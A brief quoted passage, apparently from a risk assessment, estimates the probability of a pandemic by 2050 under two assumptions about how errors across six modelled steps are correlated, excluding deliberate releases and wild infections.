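> We estimate the chance of such a pandemic by the end of 2050 at about 1 in 280 if our errors about the six steps are unrelated, and about 1 in 14 if they are fully linked. These figures exclude deliberate releases and infections caught in the wild.
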